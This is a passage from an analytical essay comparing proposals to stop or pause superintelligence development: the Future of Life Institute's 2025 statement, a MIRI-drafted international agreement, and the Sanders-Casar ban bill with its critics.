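The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement want a real refusal, but one that could end once its scientific and public conditions were met. These conditions fit the argument for waiting, because people would keep learning and could change their minds.

The signatories also address the benefits forgone, and many of them expect controllable AI tools to provide most of these. In the launch announcement, Hardin reports a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. People can oppose unregulated development and still want to win a regulated race, so this result doesn't establish the claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence.

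As a one-sentence petition, the statement understandably contains no estimate of the danger and no means of enforcement, but a government could not act on it as it stands. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement that would supply much of what is missing. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, with verification because the parties don't trust each other. People would keep the safe AI applications they already have. The plan sets out how a prohibition could work, but it needs the cooperation of two governments that have so far shown little interest in slowing down.

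### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and have that agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violators and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls. It covers enforcement in far more detail than the petition does. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the present Congress.

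The bill's critics focus on what it would ban. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That standard is much lower than outperforming everyone at nearly everything, and many people would say that current models already meet it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. Cappelletti gives a slightly narrower definition, a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, but it leaves the same doubt about whether current models are covered. If the ban covered tools that people use every day, its sponsors would have to count the loss of those tools among its harms, and could no longer say that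 the bill concerned only a future danger.

The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) often criticizes AI companies and wants a federal agency for AI. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus is willing to consider a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. The objection to permanence is strong, because waiting is valuable when people can act on what they learn, and the sponsors' summary sets no conditions for lifting the ban. A later Congress could repeal it, but supporters of repeal would have to win a new political fight even if scientists had solved the problem. The sponsors could remove this weakness by adopting the petition's conditions.

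None of the three proposals estimates how likely a catastrophe would be with the proposed rule and without it. A Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. But this describes only the risk without a ban, and the bill might change the odds very little if development moved abroad. Lifland, Gould and Bostock come closest to a comparison, but they estimate months of delay. To estimate lives saved, they would also have to estimate how much safer each month would make the eventual system.
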